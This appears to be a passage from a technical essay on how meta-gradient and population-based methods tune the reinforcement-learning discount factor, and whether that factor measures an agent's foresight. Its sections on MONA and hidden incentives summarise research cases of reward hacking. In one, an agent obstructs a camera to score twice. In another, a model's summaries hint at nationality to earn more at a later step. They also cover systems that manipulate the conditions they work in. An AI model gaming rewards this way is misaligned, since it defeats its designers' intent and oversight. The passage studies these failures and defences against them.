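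Zahavy and colleagues also varied the two discount factors separately in five games. Changing the initial γ within the range 0.99 to 0.999 had little effect on STACX's scores, although these values correspond to horizons from 100 to 1,000 steps. In James Bond and Chopper Command, lowering the outer discount factor reduced the score, though less than lowering a fixed γ did in IMPALA. *Meta-Policy Gradients* (2020), a survey of these methods, also interprets the results as showing that a high outer discount factor tended to do better. Both results from the five games fit the view's prediction, but they are about scores, which depend on much more than the final γ.

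The median score over 57 games rose from 243% for IMPALA to 364% for STACX. STACX also adapted many settings besides γ and had the auxiliary policies, so the gain, which is sometimes taken as evidence for adapting γ, may have come from those other changes. Zahavy and colleagues caution that the changing settings show that adaptation happens, not that it directly helps.

Their comparisons with fewer changes are more informative about γ. The 243% baseline already used a fixed γ of 0.995, the value to which the main policy's γ converges, so any benefit from adapting γ would have to come from how it changed during training rather than from its final value. They found no such benefit when they adapted γ alone without giving it to the network as an input, as the median was 240%. When they adapted both γ and λ and did provide the input, the median was 280.6%. Much of the improvement that Xu and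 colleagues found in 2018 may therefore depend on the extra input, or on combining it with a changing γ.

### An undiscounted outer objective

A stricter test is to remove discounting from the outer objective. If agents adopt the outer objective's horizon, γ should then rise towards 1 in every task. In *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019) used meta-gradients with γ′ = 1 to see whether they could do without a hand-set discount factor.

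The first experiment used a chain of nine states. The agent starts in the middle, loses a point whenever it moves left, and gains a reward whenever it moves right, with a larger reward at the right-hand end. Fixed discount factors between 0.5 and 0.9 worked best. The adaptive agent started at 0.95, where learning was poor, and lowered its γ until it did about as well as an agent with the best fixed value. Since every step to the right is rewarded immediately, a short horizon does no harm here and makes the agent's returns less noisy.

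On Atari, the adaptive horizons grew to almost 1,000 steps or more in Robotank, Bank Heist and Tutankham, while γ fell during training in Surround and Double Dunk. Adapting γ gave a slightly better median score than a tuned, fixed γ. An agent that learned directly from undiscounted returns did very badly overall, although it beat some of the leading agents of the time at Bowling.

These results support the view that the best horizon varies with the game. They are hard to reconcile with the idea that the agent simply takes γ from the outer objective, whose discount factor was the same in every game. The horizons in steps don't translate directly into seconds, because the agent also learned how many times to repeat each action, up to six.

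Hessel and colleagues then tested the whole system on 28 simulated control tasks without retuning it. It did much better than an agent with the usual Atari settings, including a fixed γ. Because the two agents also differed in several other ways, the experiment is stronger evidence of the danger of carrying settings from one domain to another than of the effect of γ in particular.

### When the outer objective borrows the agent's horizon

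An outer objective with γ′ = 1 may have a shorter horizon than that value implies. Hessel and colleagues calculated it on stretches of 15 steps, and such calculations normally bootstrap from a value function. If that value function was learned with γ = 0.99, a steady reward of 1 point per step is worth 100 points under it. The supposedly undiscounted return is then 115 points, 15 from the stretch itself and 100 from the value function, even if the game has thousands of steps left.

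Bonnet, Midgley and Laterre (2022) showed in *Debiasing Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning by Learning the Outer Value Function* that this can move γ the wrong way. In the earlier submarine calculation, the outer objective used the correct value of waiting at γ′ = 0.995, which is 1.82 points. Suppose it is instead computed from one step of reward plus the discounted estimate of the agent's own value function, trained at γ = 0.98. After one step of waiting, that function's estimate for the 3 points is 3 × 0.98⁹⁹ = 0.41. Waiting then appears to be worth 0.995 × 0.41 = 0.40 points, less than the single point, and the meta-gradient changes from about +0.21 to −0.15.

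The algorithm therefore lowers γ, which makes the value function undervalue the delayed points even more. In this example, γ falls if it starts below about 0.989 and rises if it starts above that, so the outcome depends on the starting value, contrary to what the view predicts.

Bonnet and colleagues tested this on a small task in which the first action has long-delayed effects. The agents started at γ = 0.95 with γ′ = 1, and used exact values so that estimation errors could not affect the result. With the ordinary method, γ fell and the agents settled on a short-sighted policy. When Bonnet and colleagues gave the outer objective a separate value function for γ′, γ rose and the agents solved the task. The results were averages over ten random seeds.

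They also trained agents to play Snake on a six-by-six grid, starting at γ = 0.8, a horizon of 5 steps. γ rose with both methods, but with the separate value function it rose faster and the agents learned more quickly. Both versions eventually reached the maximum score. The researchers chose low starting values to make the problem visible, so these experiments show that the bias can be serious, but not how often it is.

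The bias may also help explain why γ matters so much as a network input. With this input, the network can estimate values for any γ, including γ′, which the reviewer in 2018 considered an important advantage. Without it, the outer objective has to use values learned under the agent's current γ, which could have contributed to the drop to 183%, along with the problem of outdated values.

The bias may have caused some of the low discount factors that Hessel and colleagues reported, in which case a better outer objective would have produced longer horizons. But it can't easily account for horizons that grew to 1,000 steps, and in the nine-state chain a low γ did work better.

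Population-based training avoids the problem when it scores agents on complete episodes, because the score doesn't use a value function. In DexPBT, however, the best agent in the two-armed task ended with a horizon of 89 steps, even though the outer objective was undiscounted. If agents simply took their horizon from the outer objective, it would have been as long as the episode. Even when the outer measure is correct, the agent's ability to learn affects which γ scores best.

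### Learned update rules

*Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (Xu, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2020) later introduced FRODO, a system that replaces the inner loop's return formula, including γ, with a more flexible learned target. A second network, the meta-network, takes a stretch of experience as input and outputs a target for the agent's value estimate. Meta-gradients train the meta-network while the agent learns.

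In a small game called Catch, such a rule acquired a longer horizon from its outer objective, as the view holds. A pellet falls down the screen, and the agent has to move a paddle under it. The reward comes only when the pellet lands. The inner loop received three steps of experience at a time, too few to play perfectly by looking ahead, but the outer objective used the complete return. FRODO learned to play perfectly, which means that its rule had learned to bootstrap.

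On Atari, FRODO learned more slowly than IMPALA at first but had a higher median score after 16 billion frames. In a closer study of eight games, its learned targets differed considerably from the usual discounted return in every game except Pong, and the differences changed during training.

Even so, a hand-set discount factor remained in three places:

- The outer objective was an ordinary actor-critic objective based on discounted returns.
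- The meta-network received the discount factor as one of its inputs.
- An extra penalty encouraged each target Gₜ to equal Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁, the same relation that holds between successive discounted returns.

Without the penalty, scores dropped significantly and learning was less stable, while a penalty ten times as strong also did worse. So FRODO had help in finding a horizon. It was given a discounted structure and could depart from it when doing so improved the outer score.

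FRODO learns a new rule in each game. Another approach trains one rule on many tasks and then uses it to train new agents. *Meta-Policy Gradients* describes a 2020 example from DeepMind, in which researchers trained a rule on small artificial tasks. Agents trained with that rule played Atari almost as well as agents trained with DQN's hand-designed rule. The researchers assigned no meaning to the agent's predictions, so training the rule also determined what the agent learned to predict. The rule still took γ as an input, so the person who sets γ partly determines the horizon for each new task.

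Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) greatly scaled up this approach in DiscoRL, published in *Nature*. They trained a population of agents, each in its own environment, with one shared meta-network that determined how all of them learned. Meta-gradients updated the meta-network to improve the agents' performance. They discovered one version of the learning rule on the 57 Atari games, and another on those games plus two more varied collections of tasks. Both versions could train agents in environments not used to discover them.

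The outer loop in DiscoRL still needs a definition of good performance, and therefore some weighting of later rewards, even if all rewards are weighted equally. The project's public description doesn't specify that weighting, but it reports that the learned predictions picked up events on moderate timescales, such as large rewards and future changes in how random the agent's actions would be. Those timescales might come from the outer objective, the tasks, or what the agents could learn to predict. Retraining the rule with a different outer discount factor, and checking whether the timescales of its predictions changed, would help separate these explanations.

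## How far ahead the selection process looks

The outer loop evaluates each γ by how well the agent plays after a limited amount of further learning. In PBT, that amount is the selection interval, the training between two rounds of comparison and copying. With meta-gradients, it is usually a single update of the agent's network. The outer loop will tend to reject a γ that needs more learning than that to improve the agent's play, even if its objective counts every reward in an episode equally.

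How far ahead the selection process looks has little to do with the length of an episode. An interval of a million steps has room for more than a thousand full matches of two-a-side football, so fitness can fully count goals scored late in a match. But it leaves out whatever the agent would have learned in the next million steps. This matters for γ because a longer discount horizon often improves performance only after the value function has adjusted to it.

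Suppose that after t million steps, an agent with γ = 0.99 scores 100(1 − e^(−t/10)) and an agent with γ = 0.997 scores 150(1 − e^(−t/30)).

| Training | Score at γ = 0.99 | Score at γ = 0.997 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million steps | 10 | 5 |
| 10 million steps | 63 | 43 |
| 30 million steps | 95 | 95 |
| 100 million steps | 100 | 145 |

PBT would discard the higher γ at the first comparison if the interval were 1 or 10 million steps, but would keep it if the interval were 100 million steps, even though the outer objective is the same.

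A population could therefore settle on a low γ even if its agents could learn well with a high one. That would weaken the view that selection lengthens horizons, and it would also mean that a low γ doesn't prove that limits on learning caused it. But the bias need not favour a low γ. The submarine's delayed points were easiest to learn at a γ of about 0.997, and in a game full of such choices a higher γ might improve scores sooner.

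### Greedy selection in populations

Jaderberg and colleagues called PBT "inherently greedy" when they introduced it in 2017. The usual example is the learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the network. Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021) point out in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* that people who tune it by hand often keep it high for much of training and lower it late. If an agent's learning rate is lowered early, the agent improves quickly because it fine-tunes the strategy it already has. It wins the next comparison, and its copies then learn too slowly to find a better strategy.

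Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, measured how much frequent selection harms performance over a long run. They trained 32 agents on simulated robots and, every million steps, replaced the worst quarter with altered copies of the best quarter. For comparison, they ran a random search, in which 32 agents kept their initial random settings throughout. They also tested their own method, which splits the 32 agents into four groups, with selection every 1, 10, 25 or 50 million steps. The table gives the best agent's score, averaged over the middle half of seven runs.

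| Robot | Random search, 50 million steps | PBT, 50 million | Random search, 1 billion | PBT, 1 billion | Mixed intervals, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |

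On Walker2D, a two-legged walking robot, ordinary PBT was ahead of random search at 50 million steps but gained only 48 points over the next 950 million, while random search more than doubled its score. The reversal was smaller or absent on the other robots. PBT fell behind on HalfCheetah and Ant after a near tie, was already behind on Humanoid at 50 million steps, and stayed slightly ahead on Hopper.

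The groups with different intervals exchange agents asymmetrically. When a slow group takes in a stronger agent from a faster one, it copies the agent's weights but not its settings, so it doesn't inherit settings that were chosen greedily. Copying the settings as well lowered scores on most of the robots, particularly Humanoid.

Longer intervals also helped without mixing. Doulazmi and colleagues ran ordinary PBT at each of the four intervals, and most of the slower populations beat random search. An interval of 50 million steps worked best on Humanoid and 25 million on HalfCheetah. An interval can be too long, though, because weak agents then train for longer and the settings adapt less often.

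None of this is direct evidence about γ, because the experiment kept γ fixed and tuned only the learning rate and the entropy cost, which is the bonus for acting unpredictably. Doulazmi and colleagues chose these two settings as especially prone to greedy selection. γ might behave similarly, since lowering it also makes updates less noisy, but lowering it also changes the agent's objective, which could reduce the score immediately.

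PBT can still favour short-term gains when it uses a more sophisticated search for settings. Some versions replace random mutation with Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model to predict which settings will bring the largest gain over the next interval. *To be greedy, or not to be* (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2025) showed that the theoretical guarantees for these versions are that, with enough data, their returns approach those of the greedy schedule, which does best at each interval. Those returns may be well below those of the best schedule for the whole run.

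### Different intervals with the discount factor in the search

At least two studies have varied the selection interval while tuning γ. In *Bayesian Generational Population-Based Training*, Wan, Lu and colleagues (2022) tuned γ and eight other learning settings in populations of eight agents. With a constant interval of a million steps, agents often got stuck on two of the robots, Hopper and Humanoid. The one-legged Hopper learned to stand up, which earns a reward for surviving, but not to move. Humanoid learned to get by without using its knee.

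Wan and colleagues then started with an interval of 5 million steps and gradually shortened it to 1 million. The average return of ordinary PBT rose from 7,498 to 7,954 on Humanoid and from 1,667 to 2,002 on Hopper. Two Bayesian versions also improved on both robots. But with seven runs each, only one of the six gains is more than twice its standard error.

γ had plenty of room to rise in these runs. It could start anywhere between 0.9 and 0.9999 with equal probability, so about half of the first agents would have had horizons under 20 steps and only a tenth would have had horizons over 100. Wan and colleagues describe a falling learning rate and a growing batch size across tasks, but they don't compare the γ that populations reached with the two interval schedules.

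Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025), in *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts*, used the same range for γ and tested intervals of 1%, 3.3%, 10% and 33.3% of training, or 1.5 million to 50 million steps. The versions of PBT they compared did best with the two longer intervals on Humanoid and the two shorter ones on Hopper. Their own method starts with the shortest interval and doubles it whenever progress stalls. It did much worse when they held the interval constant.

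Both studies suggest that the interval matters when γ is among the tuned settings, but they report its effect on scores, not on γ. A longer interval might improve scores on Humanoid through the learning rate or any of the other seven settings, without changing γ.

### One update ahead

Meta-gradient methods usually evaluate a setting over a much shorter stretch of training than population-based training does. In the 2018 Atari experiments, one update used about 640 steps of experience, whereas a population with selection every million steps trains for roughly 1,600 times as many steps before each selection.

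Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, studied how a short lookahead affects the choice of learning rates in ordinary neural network training. They found that even when the outer loop looked 100 updates ahead, it chose learning rates several orders of magnitude too small, which they call short-horizon bias. A lower rate reduces the noise in the weights immediately, but the lost progress would appear only over thousands of later updates, which the outer objective doesn't cover.

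γ could suffer from a similar bias because part of its effect comes through the value function. Consider an agent that trains a policy and a value function together, with an outer objective that scores only the policy. In the first update, γ changes the returns from which both of them learn. The improved value estimates can't help the policy until the second update, unless the two share part of a network. A meta-gradient taken through a single update therefore misses this benefit.

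In *One Step at a Time*, Bonnet, Caron and colleagues (2021) tested longer look-aheads on the game Snake, using a 12-by-12 grid where the highest possible return is 143. Their algorithm makes n trial updates, takes the meta-gradient through all of them, and then keeps only the first. It tuned γ, λ and two weights in the learning objective. The results are averages over three random seeds.

| Updates ahead | Final return | Standard deviation of the meta-gradient (one update = 1) |
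|---|---|---|
| None (fixed settings) | 67 | – |
| 1 | 85 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 114 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 97 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 86 | 23.5 |
| Up to 3, mixed | 115 | 1.7 |
| Up to 5, mixed | 113 | 2.6 |

Looking three updates ahead gave a higher average return than looking one ahead, but looking ten ahead was no better than one because the meta-gradient became so noisy. The size of the gain is uncertain because returns when looking one ahead varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 28. The comparison also leaves out the extra play needed for trial updates.

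The mixed versions average the meta-gradients for different look-aheads. The meta-gradient for a look-ahead of i updates has weight κ^(i−1), where 1/(1 − κ) = n. So κ is a discount factor on the agent's future learning instead of its future rewards, and n is the effective horizon in updates.

This experiment comes closest to showing how the look-ahead affects γ. γ started at 0.99, the same as the outer value γ′, and Bonnet and colleagues report that the snake's horizon lengthened as it played better. Of the four settings, γ seemed the most closely tied to performance. They also report that γ adapted more slowly when the look-ahead was too short, or so long that noise dominated. With the short look-ahead, the horizon seems to have still lengthened, but later.

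They also tested a simpler task, the ten-state prediction chain from the 2018 paper, and removed the noise in the meta-gradients by averaging 256 of them at every update. Every state's γ started at 0.5. Looking 5 or 10 updates ahead worked better than looking one ahead, and the discount factors converged faster. With a short look-ahead, γ rose more slowly before signals and fell more slowly before noise, so the bias here was more toward the starting value than toward a short horizon.

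Flennerhag, Schroecker and colleagues (2021), in *Bootstrapped Meta-Learning*, found a way to look further ahead with less computation. *Meta-Gradients in Non-Stationary Environments* (2022) describes the best-studied version. The agent makes K updates, then makes more under its current settings. The resulting policy becomes a target, and the outer loop changes the settings so that the agent would get closer to that target in the first K updates. The meta-gradient passes through only those K updates, however far ahead the target is.

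Using the current settings to produce the target risks circularity. If γ is too low, further training may simply make the policy better at pursuing short-term rewards. Flennerhag and colleagues acknowledge that the target needs some grounding outside the learned rule. Their method substantially improved Atari scores, but we can't tell from the scores whether looking further ahead raised γ.

### Discount factors that spread with good weights

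Even with a long interval, a rising γ in one population is weak evidence that selection favours long horizons. An agent may win a comparison because it found a good strategy by chance, and its γ is then copied along with its weights, whether or not that γ contributed to the win.

Copying weights can raise scores without any tuning. Doulazmi and colleagues gave 32 agents the same fixed settings and let them copy only weights. On HalfCheetah and Walker2D, this beat 32 agents that trained independently, and PBT did worse on both robots when it also tuned the settings. Copying doesn't always help, because it can make a population too uniform to find better strategies. Elsewhere, it fell behind independent training.

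An experiment with language models gives an idea of how large the effect can be. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) trained groups of 8 models on logic puzzles. Starting from poor settings, independent models averaged 40.9% correct. Models that copied one another without changing any settings averaged 70.1%, and models that also changed settings averaged 76.4%. Copying alone accounts for about four fifths of the gain. When the models started from well-tuned settings, changing the settings did not raise the average.

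Successful settings may also depend partly on the particular weights they were used with. When Chebykin and colleagues trained new agents from scratch with the best schedules their method had found for Humanoid, the typical score fell from 9,272 to 6,939. Copying weights between agents isn't the only possible reason, because schedules from a method that doesn't do this lost about as much. Picking the best of several noisy runs always selects partly for luck. In either case, the γ of a winning agent is a poor guide to the γ that would work best for another.

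One agent's γ can take over a population quickly. Suppose that in every round, copies of the best 8 of 32 agents replace the worst 8. If one agent and its descendants keep winning, they fill the whole population in six rounds. Even if the outcome of every comparison were random, a rough calculation suggests that all 32 agents would descend from a single founder after about a hundred rounds. A run of a billion steps with selection every million steps has a thousand rounds.

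Thirty-two rising curves of γ may therefore amount to a single observation. Mutation also makes γ drift, even without selection on it. If each mutation randomly multiplies or divides 1 − γ by 1.2, 25 mutations in one line of descent typically change the horizon by a factor of about 2.5, for example from 100 steps to 250 or 40. In the football population whose γ rose, a replaced agent copied each setting only half of the time, which weakens the link between γ and the weights but doesn't remove it.

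### An experiment that would decide

Many independent populations could train on the same task, all starting at γ = 0.99 and differing only in their selection interval. Walker2D would be a good task because greedy selection did so much damage there. Over a billion steps, intervals of 1, 5 and 25 million steps would give 1,000, 200 and 40 rounds of selection. Fitness would be the undiscounted score over complete episodes, and γ would be the only setting that changes during training.

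A population that selects 25 times as often also mutates γ 25 times as often, so γ would drift further if the mutations stayed the same size. Smaller mutations would correct for this. Changing 1 − γ by a factor of 1.04 every million steps produces about as much drift as changing it by a factor of 1.2 every 25 million steps.

As in the proposed experiment with different starting values, each agent would also carry a dummy γ that has no effect on learning. If the dummy typically moves by a factor of 2.5, a doubling of the horizon would equal two standard errors with about 14 populations per interval. Doulazmi and colleagues trained 32 agents for 3 billion steps each in about 30 hours on two graphics processors. At that rate, 42 populations would take about two and a half weeks on the same hardware.

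If short intervals hold γ down, the horizon should grow with the interval and be shortest in the populations that select every million steps, while the dummy should show no such trend. If γ is limited by what the agents can learn, all three groups should settle at a similar γ, with a horizon well short of the task's full length. If γ follows the outer objective, all three should move towards 1. The best γ may also change during training, and populations with short intervals might then score higher because they can keep up with the change.

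A sweep of fixed γ values on the same task would make a low γ easier to interpret. If the fast populations settled at 0.98 while agents with γ fixed at 0.995 ended with higher scores, greedy selection would explain the low γ much better than a limit on learning would.

A first step requiring less compute would be to plot γ against the interval in the runs that Chebykin and colleagues compared, which already cover four intervals on several robots. Because nine settings change at once in those runs and none is a dummy, the plot couldn't separate selection on γ from drift, but a consistent trend across the robots would be a good reason to run the full experiment.

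## Whether the discount factor shows how far-sighted an agent is

The experiments proposed so far would measure where γ settles, but they may not show how far-sightedly the agents act, because γ only determines how an agent adds up the rewards it receives. An agent with γ = 0 can give up points now for more points much later if its rewards already reflect those later points. Short episodes or poor value estimates can also make an agent with γ = 1 act short-sightedly.

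### Optimal long-run play with γ = 0

A badly chosen shaping reward, such as too large a reward for running towards the ball in football, can change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a kind of shaping reward that never does. The designer picks any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and on each move from a state s to the next state s′ adds

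γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

These additions cancel over an episode because the agent gains a state's potential when it arrives and loses it when it leaves. If the potential is zero at the end, only −Φ of the first state remains. No action can change that amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

The theorem assumes that the agent keeps the task's own discount factor, γ_task. Suppose instead that the agent has γ = 0 and that the potential is V\*(s), the highest long-run return available from each state. The agent then picks the action with the highest average value of

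r + γ_task V\*(s′) − V\*(s)

where r is the ordinary reward. The last term is the same for every action. The first two add up to the return from taking the action now and playing as well as possible afterwards, and the action with the highest such return is by definition the best one in the long run. An agent with a horizon of a single step therefore plays the whole task optimally.

For example, suppose the submarine must choose between 1 point now and 3 points after 100 steps, the score is undiscounted (γ_task = 1), and the game offers no other points. V\* is then 3 before the choice and throughout the wait, and 0 once the submarine has taken the single point.

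| Action | Points now | V\* afterwards | Reward with the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the point | 1 | 0 | 1 + 0 − 3 = −2 |
| Wait | 0 | 3 | 0 + 3 − 3 = 0 |

Without the addition, an agent with γ = 0 compares 1 with 0 and takes the point. With the addition, it compares −2 with 0 and waits. An ordinary agent would need a γ above 0.989 to wait.

The same holds for values of γ in between. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, give the agent a discount factor of mγ_task, where m is between 0 and 1, and add (1 − m)γ_task h(s′) to its reward, where h is a guess at V\*. If the guess is exactly right, the long-run value of an action is

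r + (1 − m)γ_task V\*(s′) + mγ_task V\*(s′) = r + γ_task V\*(s′)

whatever m is. Every γ from 0 to γ_task then leads to the same best policy, and nobody could work out the agent's γ by watching it play. The evolved rewards in the football experiments could have a similar effect.

### Where the foresight comes from

Anyone who knew V\* would already have solved the task, so in practice the designer has to use an estimate of it as the potential. A bad estimate may slow learning but doesn't change the best policy if γ is left unchanged. But when γ is set to 0, the agent's only information about the future comes from the potential. If the potential put the value of waiting at 0.9 points instead of 3, the submarine would take the single point.

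The estimate doesn't have to be accurate as long as it ranks states well. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of ten states and a γ_task of 0.9. They took one estimate from a policy that moved at random and another from a short-sighted policy. The random policy earned less from the starting state, but its values followed the same trend along the chain as V\*. An agent with γ = 0.45 found the best policy when it used the random policy's values, but not when it used the short-sighted policy's values.

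*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, uses the idea as a safety measure against multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes several steps to earn a high reward in a way its designers would not want. The agents maximise only the immediate reward, which is equivalent to γ = 0, but that reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later.

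In one test, an agent in a small grid world is meant to push one block into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a block go in, so an agent that first obstructs the camera's view can score twice. Agents with a long horizon learned this trick. With a one-step horizon and an accurate approval signal, the agent pushed in a single block, as intended. This took several moves, and the approval signal that guided them came from the value function of a policy that already behaved well. With noise added to the signal, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well.

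Another test shows that γ = 0 does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour. A language model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided on each loan from its summary. Nationality predicted the correct decision, so a summary that hinted at it would earn more at the second step. Ordinary training produced such hints, but training on immediate rewards did not. The hints returned when the reward for a summary was based on how well a frozen copy of the model decided the loan from it. The model still maximised only its immediate reward, but that reward now depended on the summary's effect on a later decision.

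### Selection among agents with γ = 0

An outer loop can also make agents act for the future without changing their reward. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied systems that can improve their results by changing the conditions they work in, such as a news recommender that drives away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. Setting γ to 0 seems like a simple safeguard, since an agent that ignores later rewards has no reason to improve later conditions.

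In their test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its present choice and its previous one.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. An agent with γ = 0 should still learn to defect.

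The agents learned with REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes an action more likely the more reward follows it. Each agent's policy was a single number that set its probability of defecting. PBT ran on populations of 10, 100 or 1,000 agents and mutated only the learning rate, while γ stayed at 0. Fitness was the reward on the last step of each selection interval.

The agents almost never learned to cooperate without PBT, but they often did when PBT was used with large populations and short intervals. The paper plots the rates of cooperation but doesn't list them, so its text is better evidence of a large difference than of any particular percentage.

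PBT had this effect even when it selected after every step, so that fitness covered just one reward. The explanation is that the two loops make different comparisons. REINFORCE compares the actions of one agent, and cooperating always lowers the current reward by 0.5. PBT compares agents with one another. An agent that cooperates with probability p at every step has probably cooperated on the previous step too, and its average reward is

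p − 0.5p − 0.5 = (p − 1)/2

This increases with p, so PBT tends to copy the more cooperative agents, while REINFORCE makes each agent less cooperative. Shorter intervals gave PBT more chances to outweigh the effect of REINFORCE. Short intervals made selection greedier in the robot experiments, but this result shows that they don't always favour short-sighted behaviour.

Krueger and colleagues ran two further experiments to separate the possible causes. In the first, they replaced PBT with an outer loop that maximised the sum of rewards over an interval. Cooperation then appeared only when the interval was longer than one step, so looking further ahead can also produce cooperation. In the second, they used no outer loop. Q-learning with γ = 0, which keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action, still ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, but only from a specially arranged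 start. From other starts, it always learned to defect.

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each agent to a different copy of the environment at every step. When an agent cooperates, the next agent to arrive in that copy gets the benefit, so cooperating no longer improves an agent's fitness relative to the others. With swapping, agents cooperated almost as rarely as they did without PBT. The main exception was a population of 10 with selection after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

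The remedy did not work in a simulation of news recommendation, where the system learned to predict which articles users would click on. PBT selected the most accurate of 20 systems, and predictions became accurate sooner, but users' interests also shifted faster and further. Swapping the systems between groups of users had no significant effect on these shifts. Krueger and colleagues think swapping is unsuitable there because the groups become more different from each other, so the best recommendations for one group may be wrong for another.

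The cooperation test is good evidence that γ = 0 doesn't rule out behaviour that serves the future. But the test is extremely simple and its delayed benefit arrives only one step later, so it provides little evidence about whether selection could produce long plans in the same way.

### Rewards learned for a whole lifetime

An outer loop can also extend an agent's foresight by learning its rewards. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) trained agents that never received the task's rewards directly. Instead, a separate network computed each agent's reward from its history so far in a lifetime of 50 to 5,000 episodes. Meta-gradients adjusted this network to increase the task reward over the whole lifetime. The meta-gradients passed through only five of the agent's updates, but a lifetime value function estimated the task reward for the rest of the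 lifetime.

The agent's own discount factor was 0.9, which gives a horizon of 10 steps, and its return stopped at the end of each episode. The outer discount factor was 0.99, and the outer return continued across episodes.

In one task, an episode ends when the agent reaches one of three objects. For each lifetime, the program draws the value of object A at random between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. C is the best choice for a single episode, with an average of 0.25 against 0 for A. But an agent that tries A first, then C, and afterwards always returns to the better one averages about 0.40 per episode from the third onwards. The first try at A earns 0.25 less than C would on average, and the agent makes up this difference by the end of the fourth episode.

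The learned reward led new agents to visit A and C in the first episodes and then keep returning to the more valuable one. Without this reward, an agent with γ = 0.9 and a return that ends with the episode would have no reason to explore for the benefit of later episodes.

In another version, the values of A and C swapped every 250 episodes. A few episodes before a swap, the network began to give negative rewards for the agent's current habit. The agent's choices became more random, and it adapted quickly once the values changed. Episodes last at most 10 steps, so the outer horizon of 100 steps covers at least ten of them and may have limited how early the negative rewards began.

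When Zheng and colleagues trained the reward network on the return from single episodes instead, results were worse in three of the four tasks, including both of these. This supports the view that agents take their horizon from the outer objective, though here they acquired it through the reward. An observer who looked only at γ would have estimated the agents' horizon at 10 steps and missed the actions they took to benefit later episodes.

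### A high γ without foresight

An episode's length limits the horizon however high γ is. In a 10-step episode, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.9999 increases the weight of a reward nine steps away from 91% to almost 100%, but gives no weight to anything after the episode ends. If the episode has only one step, γ has no effect.

A poor value function can also make a long horizon useless. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train a language model that works through mathematics problems at length before answering. Each token, a word or piece of a word, counts as one action. With γ = 1, a correct answer should in principle have given full credit to every token that led to it, but the model's responses soon became much shorter and its results got worse.

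One of the two causes was the usual practice of starting the value function as a copy of a model trained to score finished responses. Such a model tends to give an unfinished response a lower score the earlier it breaks off. The value therefore seems to rise as the response grows, and early tokens get too much credit. This pushed the model being trained towards short responses.

The other cause was λ, which was set to the usual 0.95. With γ = 1, the value function then learns directly from only about 20 tokens of reward. The reward for a correct answer keeps 0.6% of its weight 100 tokens before the end, and practically none 1,000 tokens before it.

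To fix this, the researchers first trained the value function on responses from a fixed model, then used λ = 1 for the value function and a lower λ for the policy. The score on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, rose from 5.6 to 49.0. γ was 1 throughout, so the improvement came entirely from better use of the same nominal horizon.

A behavioural test would measure far-sightedness more directly than γ does. Experimenters could offer an agent 1 point now or 3 points after a delay, give it enough practice, and find the longest delay it accepts. An agent that correctly maximises its discounted points at γ = 0.99 should wait up to about 109 steps. If it waits much longer, something other than γ must be making it far-sighted, and if it gives up much sooner, it hasn't learned to look as far ahead as γ allows.

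### The discount factor in language-model training

Yuan and colleagues' choice of γ = 1 is standard for language models. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks use it and that researchers rarely try other values. An episode is usually one response, which ends when the model produces an end token, so the length of the response bounds the horizon. The model partly determines that length, though researchers often impose a limit or penalise long responses.

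Here the model often receives a single reward at the end, so lowering γ mainly pushes it toward shorter answers rather than toward earlier rewards. At γ = 0.999, a reward of 1 for a correct answer is discounted to 0.90 after 100 tokens and 0.37 after 1,000. A 100-token answer that is right 41% of the time would then be worth as much as a 1,000-token answer that is always right.

Some researchers use discounting to encourage shorter reasoning. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) multiplies the reward for a correct answer by γ once for every token of reasoning, but doesn't discount the separate reward for proper formatting.

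When a model acts over several turns, the choice of γ also depends on what counts as a step. Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *GEM*, a collection of training environments for language models, point out that many projects treat a whole interaction as one action, which turns a long task into a one-step problem and in effect fixes γ at 1. In their experiment, each turn was a step, and a small model had to find a number between 1 and 50 by guessing and being told whether each guess was too high or too low. With a lower γ, the model needed fewer turns and came closer to the number needed by the best strategy, which is to halve the range each time. A lower γ therefore went with better planning in this task, because the model could get the reward sooner only by searching efficiently.

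Other projects use separate discount factors for different timescales:

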